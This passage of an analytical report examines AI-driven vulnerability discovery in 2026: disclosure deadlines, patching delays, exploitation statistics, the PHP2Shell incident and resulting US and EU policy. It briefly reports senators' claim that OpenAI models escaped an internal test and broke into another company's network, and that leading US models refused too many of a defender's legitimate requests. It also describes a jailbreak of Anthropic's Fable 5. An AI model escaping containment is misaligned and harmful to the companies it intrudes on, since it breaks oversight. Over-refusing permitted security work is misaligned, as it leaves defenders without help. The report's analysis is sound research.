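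Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they need time to write patches. Others have asked for the raw findings at once, without waiting for an outside firm to check them. Both requests make sense, because extra reports don't help a project that is already overloaded, while a project with spare staff can check findings itself and start on patches sooner.

In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises to match the pace of its reports to what maintainers can absorb, and to agree on that pace with them before sending a project large numbers of reports. It also includes a suggested patch where it can. This saves the maintainer some writing, but someone who knows the code still has to review the patch.

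If Anthropic slows its disclosures, maintainers can't fix the flaws it hasn't yet reported, while attackers may still find them. If rediscovery is rare, a slower pace does little harm and lets maintainers repair the worst flaws properly. If it's common, maintainers would at least want a short warning about the most serious flaws straight away.

The desktop software project GNOME has little capacity to handle security flaws. Its security coordinator, Michael Catanzaro, found that maintainers usually either fix a flaw within one to three weeks or miss the 90-day disclosure deadline, according to Linuxiac's *GNOME Cuts Security Disclosure Deadline From 90 to 30 Days* (2026). The same pattern would explain how Anthropic could report an average repair time of two weeks while most of the flaws it found stayed open. Catanzaro also said that reports of flaws found without AI had become rare. He planned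 to stop tracking new security issues on 1 November, and GNOME had nobody to replace him when he announced this.

GNOME cut its disclosure deadline to 30 days for flaws reported from 1 August. Anthropic will do the same for serious flaws reported from 1 January 2027, and will allow 45 days for the rest. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will go from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* reports Anthropic's reasoning that the old deadlines were based on the assumption that repairs would happen at human speed and few flaws would be rediscovered.

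A disclosure deadline puts pressure on maintainers to repair flaws but doesn't give them more time to do it. Suppose the maintainers in the invented example receive all 780 reports on one day and still repair 40 a week. With a 90-day deadline, they will have repaired 514 flaws when the researchers publish the remaining 266. With a 30-day deadline, they will have repaired 171, and the researchers will publish the remaining 609.

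Publication tells every attacker about a flaw. If the researchers instead kept the 609 flaws secret for the extra 60 days, attackers would rediscover only about 11% of them, even at a rediscovery rate of 50% a year. So in an overloaded project, the shorter deadline protects users only if it greatly speeds up repairs or if users can act on the warning, for example by switching off the affected feature. GNOME's experience suggests that maintainers make few repairs in those 60 days, but secrecy still gives users some protection during that time.

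Deadlines worked well when there were fewer reports. Murphy and Stone cite a Project Zero figure that 96.9% of the flaws it found had fixes within its 90-day window, including any extension. ITPro reports that the security researcher Marcus Hutchins suggested Project Zero's new schedule would put more pressure on already stressed defenders, and warned that maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up".

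Anthropic's policy allows some exceptions. It can give 14 more days to a maintainer who is making progress, and it will agree on a separate timetable for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. It has also added 30 days for serious flaws that have already passed the old deadline. These exceptions make the policy less harsh than its standard deadline suggests, but each one depends on a maintainer or vendor having enough time to reply to Anthropic.

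### Organisations that install patches late

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once maintainers release a fix, and it warns that the fix may not be widely installed. After the release, attackers can learn of the flaw from the patch, so rediscovery hardly matters. An organisation that hasn't updated may be in more danger from the 629 patched flaws than from the thousands that are still secret.

Many organisations are slow to install updates. Murphy and Stone call these "trailing-edge" organisations and cite a 2025 UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. The share that actually updates this quickly may be lower, since businesses don't always follow their policies.

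The 2017 WannaCry attack shows the harm that delays in installing patches can cause. It exploited a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had known about for years while it was still a zero-day. Microsoft released a patch about two months before the attack, but many people hadn't installed it. WannaCry reached hundreds of thousands of computers, caused more than $4 billion in losses and disrupted Britain's National Health Service.

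The credit agency Equifax failed in a different way. In March 2017, it learned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a free tool for building websites. Its staff began patching at once and thought they had finished within days, but they missed one old web application. Attackers got in through it in May and stole records on about 148 million Americans during the 76 days before Equifax noticed. Auditors had earlier told the company to automate its patching and keep a complete list of its software, but it had done neither in time.

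AI could have helped Equifax more by finding the forgotten application than by finding new flaws or writing patches. Murphy and Stone think models will get good at this kind of inventory, and at ruling out flaws that don't affect a particular system. They expect the benefits to arrive slowly, though. A tool that reviews code can work for thousands of companies because they all use the same few programming languages, but an inventory tool has to fit each company's mixture of old and new systems, and each company has to pay for that work itself.

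Customers, meanwhile, have more patches to install. According to Anthropic, Palo Alto Networks, one of Glasswing's partners, put over five times as many patches as usual into one release that spring, and Microsoft expected its own patch counts to keep growing. Each patch is a success for the company that wrote it, but for a customer with two technicians and a quarterly maintenance window, it adds to another queue, one whose contents attackers can read.

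Some users can't fix a flaw until a manufacturer supplies the patch. Murphy and Stone describe the 2014 case of Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL. The fix was simple, and people who ran ordinary web servers could install it quickly. Owners of industrial control systems containing the same code had to wait weeks for the manufacturer to rebuild and test its product, and those whose manufacturer had gone out of business never got a patch.

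## Whether attacks have followed discovery

If the threat framing is right, the surge in AI discoveries should lead to more exploited vulnerabilities and less time between a flaw's publication and the first attack. If the opportunity framing is right, the number of published flaws should rise without a matching rise in attacks, because defenders are fixing flaws that attackers would otherwise have used.

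Both the threat and the opportunity framing are compatible with few attacks in the first months, while attackers learn to use the tools, so early attack figures are weaker evidence than they look.

### Many more published flaws, slightly more exploited ones

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 vulnerabilities for which the first evidence of attacks appeared in the first half of 2026, 10% more than in the previous six months. Over the same period, the number of vulnerabilities published in the CVE catalogue, the standard public register, grew by 45%.

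VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation* puts the number of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2025 at 432, about 15% more than a year earlier. The summary of Garrity's podcast interview with Bressers is therefore slightly wrong to describe the number as not growing from year to year.

Attackers started using 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). That equals 1.4% of the number published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. At the earlier rate, the count would have been about 670. The decline fits the opportunity framing better than the threat framing, but the percentage compares newly exploited flaws with newly published ones, which are different sets. About 30% of the 495 had been public for more than a year before anyone saw an attack, so attackers may yet exploit many of the flaws published in 2026.

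Garrity also found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had discovered with AI. That is 1.3%, close to the overall rate, though with only 14 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%. Attackers had used one of the 126 Anthropic findings listed in the catalogue, and one or two would be expected at the overall rate. Most of Anthropic's findings had not reached maintainers, so they can't yet be assessed from attack data.

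These figures show that flaws found with AI are no more attractive to attackers than other flaws. They don't measure how often attackers use AI to find flaws, because criminals don't claim credit for such discoveries in a public catalogue.

### The time before the first attack

The median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. In 2025, a plant that installs patches every 90 days would have patched more than half of the exploited flaws before attacks were seen, but in 2026 it would have patched fewer than half in time.

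VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) breaks the delays down further:

| First evidence of an attack | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| More than a year after | 320 (36%) | 148 (30%) |

The second row changed most. In six months, attackers began using almost as many flaws in the month after publication as in all of 2025. This is what one would expect if AI were helping them work out exploits from patches, as GLM-5.3 did in Epoch AI's test on Firefox.

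However, Garrity found that attackers used about 200 flaws before or within 31 days of their publication, close to the 194 a year earlier and 196 the year before that. Part of the change may therefore be that fewer attacks came before publication and more came just after it. That would help an organisation that patches within days, but not one that patches every quarter.

Garrity told Bressers that attackers were probably moving faster, but that defenders might also be noticing attacks sooner. Earlier detection would shorten the median even if attackers hadn't sped up.

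The 80-day median is far longer than the 20-hour average that IAPS cited for April. VulnCheck groups flaws by when evidence of an attack first appears, so its median includes flaws that had been public for years. The average that IAPS cited may leave those flaws out.

### How people count exploited flaws

Nobody has a complete record of attacks. VulnCheck starts from CISA's list of exploited flaws and adds public reports from companies, researchers and people who run decoy servers set up to attract and record attacks. In the first half of 2026, 79 sources were each the first to report an attack on at least one flaw. Patchstack, which works on WordPress security, was first for 70 flaws and CISA for 19.

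A list of exploited flaws is most complete where many people are watching for attacks. A third of the 495 flaws were in content management systems, the programs that run many websites, and decoys can easily imitate these systems. VulnCheck's own decoys recorded attacks on only 61 of the 495. The figures may never include a spy's break-in at a single ministry, or a criminal's intrusion into a water company with no security staff.

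The list also counts each flaw once, however many victims there are. Garrity explained to Bressers that one entry can be a flaw a government used against a single target, and another can be one criminals used to take over hundreds of thousands of machines. If AI lets attackers use the same flaws against ten times as many organisations, the count won't change. This is a serious gap, because easier intrusions are what Murphy and Stone and Florian Roth fear.

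Other trackers report quite different numbers. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* counts 239 exploited flaws in the same six months, compared with 82 on CISA's list, and puts the growth in published flaws at only 8%, not 45%. If Flashpoint's growth figure is closer to the truth, VulnCheck's 10% rise in exploited flaws roughly kept pace with publication instead of lagging well behind it.

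The security company Rapid7 (2026) announced that "newly exploited vulnerabilities" had risen from 8% to 40% in the second quarter. Because this figure is a share, it could rise without any increase in the number of exploited flaws.

Evidence of an attack can also emerge months later. Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (2026) describes a flaw that a Chinese espionage group was using in early 2026 to hide its tracks on victims' servers. The manufacturer fixed the flaw in July, and CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 28 October. Anyone who counted attacks from the first half of the year in July would have missed these.

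### The zero-day that criminals developed with AI

On 11 May, Google reported that it had for the first time seen attackers with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), well-known criminal groups were jointly planning to attack many organisations at once. Their exploit got past two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computers over the web. It worked only with a valid username and password, so the flaw was less dangerous than one that lets anybody in.

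Google had "high confidence" that the criminals used an AI model to find the flaw and turn it into an exploit, though it didn't believe the model was its own Gemini. The program contained textbook formatting, tutorial-style comments and a severity score that the model had apparently made up.

These clues are good evidence that a model wrote the program, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model for help with the code. Google also argues that the flaw was an error in the developer's reasoning, the kind of mistake that language models are good at noticing and older tools tend to miss. That makes it plausible that a model found the flaw, but doesn't prove it.

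Google told the software's developers about the flaw, and they released a patch. Google wrote that finding the exploit early "may have prevented its use". SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own mistakes probably interfered with the attack too, so Google may not deserve all the credit for stopping it.

Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told reporters that for every such zero-day Google could trace to AI, "there are probably many more out there", but he gave no estimate. His claim has some support, because Google recognised this one by the comments and the invented score, which a more careful criminal would have deleted.

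A North Korean group also used AI, but on flaws that were already public. Google saw it send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse the flaws and test exploits for them.

### The PHP flaws: discovery and a failed secret

The largest test so far came in October, with two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. The faulty code dated from 2012 or earlier.

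People had found signs of trouble long before AI did. A PHP Foundation developer came across one of the underlying problems in 2024, according to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない*. Nobody knew of a way to exploit it, every proposed fix risked breaking existing programs, and the developers couldn't agree on one.

On 11 August 2026 the security company Calif, working with AI, showed that an attacker could use the problem to run code on a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause the same day. A third company, Wiz, reported another route on 24 August. Their tools included Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Daybreak Red, though people still chose where to look and judged the results. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that Wiz thought the exploit was "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve" and that AI had made it much easier.

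Three teams found the same weakness within two weeks. This is one case, and all three teams were defenders, but it is hard to reconcile with RAND's older estimate that about 6% of vulnerabilities are rediscovered each year.

PHP's developers planned to release the fix on 22 October. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the PHP Foundation's account of what went wrong. On the afternoon of 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to spread online, along with false details about their severity. The foundation brought the release forward to 21 October. That evening, Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit working. The next morning, Chainguard, which had received the fix in advance, released it more than six hours before the agreed time, which let attackers study it before most people could install it.

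One of the first people to post the numbers was a self-employed consultant who later apologised and said he hadn't known they were secret, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. Chainguard's chief executive defended his decision. Coordinated disclosure failed because too many people had to keep the secret for too long, not because an attacker stole it.

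Someone may have known of the flaws even earlier. Amazon later found that one of its decoy servers had recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the fix, according to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*. Amazon couldn't tell how the sender had learned of them. The PHP Foundation's director said that nobody had reported any exploitation before the fix. These statements can both be true, since Amazon found an attempt on a decoy, not a break-in.

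### The PHP flaws: many attempts and few break-ins

Britain's NCSC advised organisations to consider taking systems offline if they couldn't fix them immediately. London's Metropolitan Police, some Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia went offline, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. So did the Australian government website that carried the official advice on the flaws. TechRadar's *PHP releases emergency fixes* cites a Reuters report that health care and education sites in Europe also shut down temporarily.

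The Czech hosting company Webglobe updated the supported PHP versions on its 1,200 servers in about three hours, but it had to write its own patches for the oldest versions, which took all of the next day to install. Nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions that the project no longer supported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*. On 23 October, two days after the release, the internet-scanning company Censys still counted more than 34.4 million vulnerable installations, according to Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil*.

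The security researcher Kevin Beaumont predicted that the flaws would "lead to a mass of incidents". Cloudflare recorded millions of attempts to exploit them within about a day, and news coverage followed.

Many of those attempts weren't attacks. Webglobe's technical chief, Matúš Kosa, said in *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*, a promotional article on Lupa.cz, that the company could have boasted of fending off thousands of attacks but that this "would not be true". Most of the requests it saw came from tools people were using to check whether servers were vulnerable. PHP's security team found no working exploits among those that circulated straight after the release. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 told ITPro that AI had clearly written many of them for people who lacked the expertise to make them work.

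By 26 October there was proof that attackers could exploit the flaws in practice. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes how a researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers, which he had deliberately made easy to exploit. Another group's decoys had received more than 50,000 attack requests from 70 countries. But nobody had publicly confirmed a break-in at a real organisation, and there was no sign of mass exploitation. Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn a claim that the flaws were behind an attack on a European government agency.

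On 23 and 24 October, attackers used the PHP flaws, together with a Linux flaw that had been public since May, to take over 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell* reports that the security company Dream uncovered the campaign, and that Palo Alto Networks, whose firewalls were the target, confirmed it on 29 October. Three of the servers belonged to an organisation linked to the US government, where the attackers got into the system that manages staff accounts. Dream suspects a Chinese state group.

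The attackers looked at about 19,000 firewalls, picked out 240 that seemed vulnerable and broke into 24, plus one management server. A Dream researcher said in Cybernews' *China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network* that only about one attempt in ten worked, even though the attackers could prepare for each version of the firewall in advance. The attackers' files included signs of Claude Code and of tools that used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. It is unclear what the AI did, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers breached 25 servers, including U.S. government-linked systems*.

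Help Net Security reported that Beaumont also knew of a ransomware group using the PHP flaws to get through Palo Alto firewalls. Three weeks after the fix, ITPro could find only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and several experts thought people had overreacted. The argument continued in December, when Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether "Black October" had been an emergency or hysteria.

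So far the outcome is much closer to a limited espionage campaign than to the disaster Beaumont expected. Attackers do pursue flaws in popular web software when they have a working exploit. For example, WordPress fixed a critical flaw in its website software on 17 July, and by 19 August attackers were exploiting it around the world, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Critical WordPress vulnerabilities drive active global exploitation* (2026).

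A reliable exploit for PHP would make attacks easier, and at least one exists. The head of Trail of Bits said his company's unpublished exploit works against ordinary, fully configured servers. Some thefts may also have gone unnoticed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* points out that one form of the attack could read passwords from a server's memory without leaving a malicious program behind, and that thieves often wait weeks before using or selling what they took.

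### The outages of November

In November, a run of technical failures in the United States led many people to suspect a common cause. Airlines cancelled flights after a failure at the Federal Aviation Administration, and Microsoft's Outlook email and JPMorgan Chase's services had problems. Mother Jones found that officials had publicly tied only one failure to AI-discovered flaws, a separate outage at the National Security Agency. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said on television that an internal communications system there had gone down while the agency was installing patches for a flaw announced in October.

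The FAA blamed a flood of data from routers in Texas and Arkansas but had not found the underlying cause. JPMorgan blamed a software bug in its own hardware and said it had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Microsoft blamed an earlier network upgrade and ruled out any link to cyberattacks or AI.

Microsoft's denial is the clearest of the three. JPMorgan's explanation rules out an attack, but not the possibility that a hurried patch introduced the bug. Clayton and others in the administration thought the failures were too strange to be unconnected, but none offered evidence of a connection.

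The administration presented the disruption as a defensive opportunity, describing it as "America leading the effort to harden its digital infrastructure". Senator Mark Warner also connected the failures to AI discoveries, but he emphasised the strain of patching so many systems at once. Both assumed a connection that officials had established for only one system.

In the NSA failure and the website closures in October, people lost services because defenders were repairing flaws in a hurry or waiting for a repair. No attacker caused this harm, and neither framing predicts it. In the PHP case, it was the most visible damage.

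### Why attacks might have risen so little

One possible explanation is that few attackers use AI to find new flaws. Google's case and the files Dream recovered show that attackers have used AI, but they may not need it for discovery. Garrity suggested to Bressers that the number of attackers is limited and that they keep returning to the same products. Trinity Cyber's *Key Vulnerability Trends in 2026*, which draws on about 2.4 million attacks that the company blocked, also reports heavy use of old flaws with reliable exploits. This matches Murphy and Stone's view that attackers had more openings than they could use. To test the explanation, investigators would need to record how often they find AI tools after a break-in and how many organisations each group attacks in a month.

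Defences may instead have prevented attacks. They certainly helped with PHP, where Cloudflare immediately began filtering out known attacks for its customers. But 34.4 million installations were still vulnerable two days after the release, so patching can't explain why there were so few break-ins by then. A better explanation is that the exploit was hard to use, partly because of an older protection that shuffles the layout of a program's memory. Comparing break-ins on patched and unpatched servers over the coming year would show how much the patches themselves helped. If attackers get a reliable exploit and mostly hit the unsupported versions, the patches will have prevented many break-ins.

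Restricting Mythos may also have kept attacks down. The figures for the first half of 2026 are weak evidence either way, because they include only the first 12 weeks after Anthropic announced the model. Open-weight models were on course to match it in October or November. If the restriction was holding attackers back, zero-day attacks should rise noticeably from then on. The PHP campaign is also weak evidence, because the known break-ins came after the fix was public, when attackers no longer had to find the flaws themselves.

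Some attacks may also have gone unnoticed. The VMware flaw took most of a year to reach CISA's list, and attackers broke into the firewalls while experts were still reporting that nobody had. Garrity's conclusion in July, that the effect of AI discovery had been "real but modest", was fair given the evidence he had, but it came early. A fairer comparison would wait until mid-2027, recount the attacks on flaws published in the first half of 2026, and compare the total with the count for 2025's flaws at the same age. CISA's June directive already tells federal agencies to look for signs of a break-in before they patch. Publishing how often they find such signs would give the first direct measure of how many attacks the current lists miss.

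## How the two presentations shaped policy

A simple prediction is that officials will restrict AI models if they hear about AI vulnerability discovery as a threat, and pay for fixing vulnerabilities if they hear about it as a defensive opportunity. Governments have made enough decisions since August 2025 to test this, but they made them amid budget fights, an election campaign and rivalry with China, so a decision that followed a briefing may have had other causes.

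### What framing experiments suggest

Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment gives some reason to expect that wording affects officials' decisions. Changing the wording cut the share of students choosing the certain option by 50 percentage points, and it affected physicians too. If officials responded even a fifth as strongly, the wording of a briefing could change the minds of ten in a hundred of them, which might settle a close decision.

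But the experiment measured people's willingness to gamble, not whether they would restrict a technology. People who read about deaths became more willing to take a risk, and it isn't obvious which cyber policy is the risky one. Even restricting a model, which looks cautious, could leave defenders without a tool that attackers soon get anyway. The experiment therefore suggests that framing can matter, but not that presenting AI as a threat leads to restrictions.

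The participants were students, not government officials deciding how to respond to cyberattacks, and each saw only one version of the question. Most people briefed on Mythos heard about both the danger and the defensive use, and they had weeks to consult lawyers, colleagues and companies with a stake in the decision. This probably weakens the effect of any single presentation. But the students couldn't lose their jobs over their answers, and an official who expects to be blamed for an attack may give a warning extra weight.

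The effect of framing is also hard to isolate because the briefings mostly used emphasis framing, which gave the two versions different information. An official who changes her mind after hearing that most flaws have no patch may be responding to that fact rather than to the way it was framed.

The policy record can show whether decision-makers cited a discovery result, how they described it and what other pressures favored the same decision. Isolating the effect of presentation would take an experiment that randomly gave officials one of two accurate accounts of the same result, one stressing attack and the other defense, then asked them to divide a fixed budget between limiting access to models and repairing software. A link between a result and a decision counts as documented if the people responsible for the decision cited the result. It is plausible if the decision's content fits the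 result and there is other evidence of a connection, such as reports from people close to the decision. It is unsupported if the only evidence is timing, or if the record points to another cause.

### DARPA's open-source release and extra prizes

DARPA released four of the seven finalists' systems as open-source software on the day it announced the results of the AI Cyber Challenge, and later made all seven available. A year earlier, DARPA (2024) had required teams to agree to the release before they could compete in the final or accept a prize, so the timing is not evidence that good results prompted the release. DARPA wanted to help defenders from the start, which explains both the release and how it later presented the contest.

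At the contest's final, DARPA and ARPA-H added $1.4 million in prizes for teams that integrate their technology into software relevant to critical infrastructure, including hospital systems, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. CyberScoop reported that the money would go to participants who can demonstrate such a deployment. The contest itself did not measure deployment.

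The result plausibly led to the prizes, since a poor performance would have made it hard to justify paying for deployment. The public presentation can't have caused them, because the agencies announced the results and the money together. ARPA-H had already committed $20 million to the contest's prizes and to moving the technology into practical use. The extra sum was modest, slightly less than Theori's third-place prize.

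### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order doesn't mention Mythos, the DARPA contest or any other AI vulnerability discovery result.

One section of the order required officials to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to select those partners. The order expressly rules out using this section to create a mandatory licence.

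Another part of the order, on defence, gave CISA 30 days to issue directives and guidance to speed up the protection of civilian government systems. CISA also had to help agencies, states and infrastructure operators get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteered. The clearinghouse is meant to prevent duplicated scanning, check reported vulnerabilities, prioritise repairs and help distribute patches.

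That is a sensible answer to the backlog of unpatched flaws, but the order provides no new money for it. Officials only had to determine whether existing grant programmes had funds for applicants "developing advanced AI vulnerability detection". Open-source maintainers already receive far more findings than they can patch, so a grant for detection could add to their backlog.

The administration described the order mainly as a way to help American companies lead in AI while protecting the country. The White House's public fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), promises that the "best and safest tech" will be deployed quickly against threats and contrasts Trump's approach with what it calls the Biden administration's top-down regulation.

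Officials seem to have been more alarmed in private. On 13 May Axios reported that the White House was considering executive action after the release of increasingly powerful models such as Mythos. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) says that Treasury Secretary Bessent had taken the lead on the administration's response to Mythos. According to Lawfare, which cites Politico, he pushed for an order because he feared that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was moving too slowly on risks to infrastructure and finance.

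JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, may have added to the pressure. Politico (2026) reported that he had told Bessent he was concerned about the speed of the government's response and the need to coordinate with companies. Dimon had missed the April meeting at which Bessent warned other bank chiefs. If the report is right, a banker gave officials a reason to act on a threat they had themselves warned banks about. This evidence makes it plausible that Mythos led to the order, but it relies heavily on unnamed sources.

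Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called Trump's AI executive order a "rehash" of Biden's 2023 order, bipartisan legislation and three years of intelligence bills (Office of Sen. Warner, *Warner Statement on Trump's AI Executive Order*, 2026). Warner had a political reason to deny Trump credit. Even so, older proposals could well explain much of the order's content, though not why it came in June.

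An earlier draft of the order would have allowed the government up to 90 days of access before a planned release, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The final version allows 30. Framing can't easily explain this change, and Mythos had not become less capable in the meantime. Disagreement among White House officials about how aggressive new rules should be, which Axios had reported, seems a likelier reason.

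The executive order has some similarities to the letter that 35 House members sent to Cairncross in May, such as a system for handling large numbers of reports and early access for trusted defenders. But the White House was already considering an order when the letter arrived. A draft leaked nine days later, and *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the final text as nearly identical to that draft. The letter may have contributed, but there was little time for it to influence the text.

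### The export controls of 12 June

Ten days after the administration signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down worldwide within hours, according to a letter from five senators published by the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026).

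The trigger was a jailbreak, a way to make a model do something its safeguards should prevent. Lau and colleagues write that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told Bessent about a jailbreak of Fable 5, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused officials' request to withdraw the models voluntarily.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular program and fix any flaws in it. The demonstration identified a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find.

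Anthropic presented the model's behaviour as the kind of repair work defenders do every day, while the government apparently saw a failed safeguard. Of the disagreements on record, this one comes closest to being purely about framing. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a model that fixes a flaw also reveals where it is, and the person who asked for the fix could exploit the flaw instead.

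This account comes from only one side. The government's letter contained no details of the security concern, and Anthropic worked out the reason from what officials told it. The senators also referred to a narrow jailbreak finding, which supports that part of the account. The link between the finding and the restriction is therefore documented, but outsiders don't know how Jassy or Bessent's staff described the finding to the decision-makers.

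Other motives are possible. Amodei had just refused a request from senior officials, and Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon. Many observers thought another presidential memorandum that month was aimed at the company.

At first, White House officials wanted a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of Anthropic's leading models, which security experts said might be impossible. On 26 June the Commerce Department restored Mythos 5 to roughly 100 vetted US companies, federal agencies and national laboratories, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely. Anthropic had added a safeguard against the jailbreak and begun work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on shared standards for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

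OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models without restrictions that month, but at the White House's request it limited them to a small group of vetted organisations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a leaked memo that this was not the company's "preferred" method.

The senators worried that such restrictions hurt defenders. They wrote that in July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into another company's network. That company then had to investigate the intrusion with a Chinese model because the leading American ones refused too many of its requests. The senators warned generally that American companies might overcorrect in response to a secret and unpredictable process, but they didn't blame the June controls for these refusals.

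They asked the administration to work with Congress on a law and to explain how it would tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability that poses an unacceptable risk, but they did not oppose restrictions as such. Anthropic also wanted a legal process through which governments could block unsafe releases. In response to the June order, Amodei had proposed mandatory outside testing, so the company was asking for firmer rules before the government restricted its models.

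### Glasswing's expansion and the European Union

On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. They were based in more than 15 countries, and many maintained software that other organisations depend on. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

Anthropic cited a threat as its reason for expanding access to the model, although a simple prediction would be that a threat leads to tighter access. It expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months and warned that some might release them without safeguards. It ended the announcement with an opportunity, the hope of "a permanent advantage for defenders". Anthropic also promised to gradually shift its support from finding vulnerabilities to getting patches written and installed.

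Anthropic explained the expansion by citing the discovery results, but it also had other reasons. It was promoting Claude Security in the same announcement, and outsiders had complained about gaps among the first partners.

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was negotiating for access at about the same time. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA would be the first EU body to get the model, which officials feared attackers might use against key systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos* described weeks of contentious talks. An ENISA spokesperson confirmed the discussions but said the two sides had not settled the terms, according to Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. One open question was how much access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return.

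European officials who feared Mythos tried to obtain it. Their fear plausibly helped motivate them, though they may also have wanted to avoid depending on American agencies for information. Anthropic didn't name ENISA in its announcement the next day.

Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Mythos in April and published the results, so British officials didn't have to rely on Anthropic's description. Britain's warnings were among the strongest anywhere, but in the measures that came with them in May, it told banks and other organisations to patch faster and prepare for attacks, and placed no limits on the models.

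The American tests created by the June order are classified, although officials can share the results with developers and researchers. Outsiders will therefore find it harder to check whether officials describe the results fairly when they call a model dangerous or useful for defence.

### Warnings and bills from the Senate

Two days after the order, Warner (2026) used the threat framing in a letter to state governors. He wrote that their states' infrastructure faced "growing and underappreciated threats" from adversaries with AI tools. He blamed federal agencies for abandoning their leadership and urged governors to strengthen their states' defences immediately.

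On 10 June, Sen. Warner introduced a bill that cites Mythos as a reason for acting. According to his office's *Warner Introduces Bill to Update Our Country's Cybersecurity Plans* (2026), the bill would require CISA to update the security plans for all 16 critical infrastructure sectors within nine months, and then every two years. CISA would also have to assess each sector's exposure to AI-enhanced attacks, deepfakes, robotics and other technological threats.

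The link to Mythos is documented, but some plans were out of date long before it. A presidential memorandum already required updates every two years, and some plans had gone more than a decade without one. Mythos gave Warner a timely argument for enforcing a neglected rule. The bill does not restrict any AI model, and his press release does not mention funding. A new plan could help a water company decide which old equipment to replace, but somebody would still have to pay for the replacement.

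Warner went further in July, proposing mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) noted that he was running for re-election and had made AI a defining issue of the campaign. The July proposal fits the prediction that threats lead to restrictions better than his June bill does. He put forward both within six weeks, so his view of the threat alone can't explain the difference.

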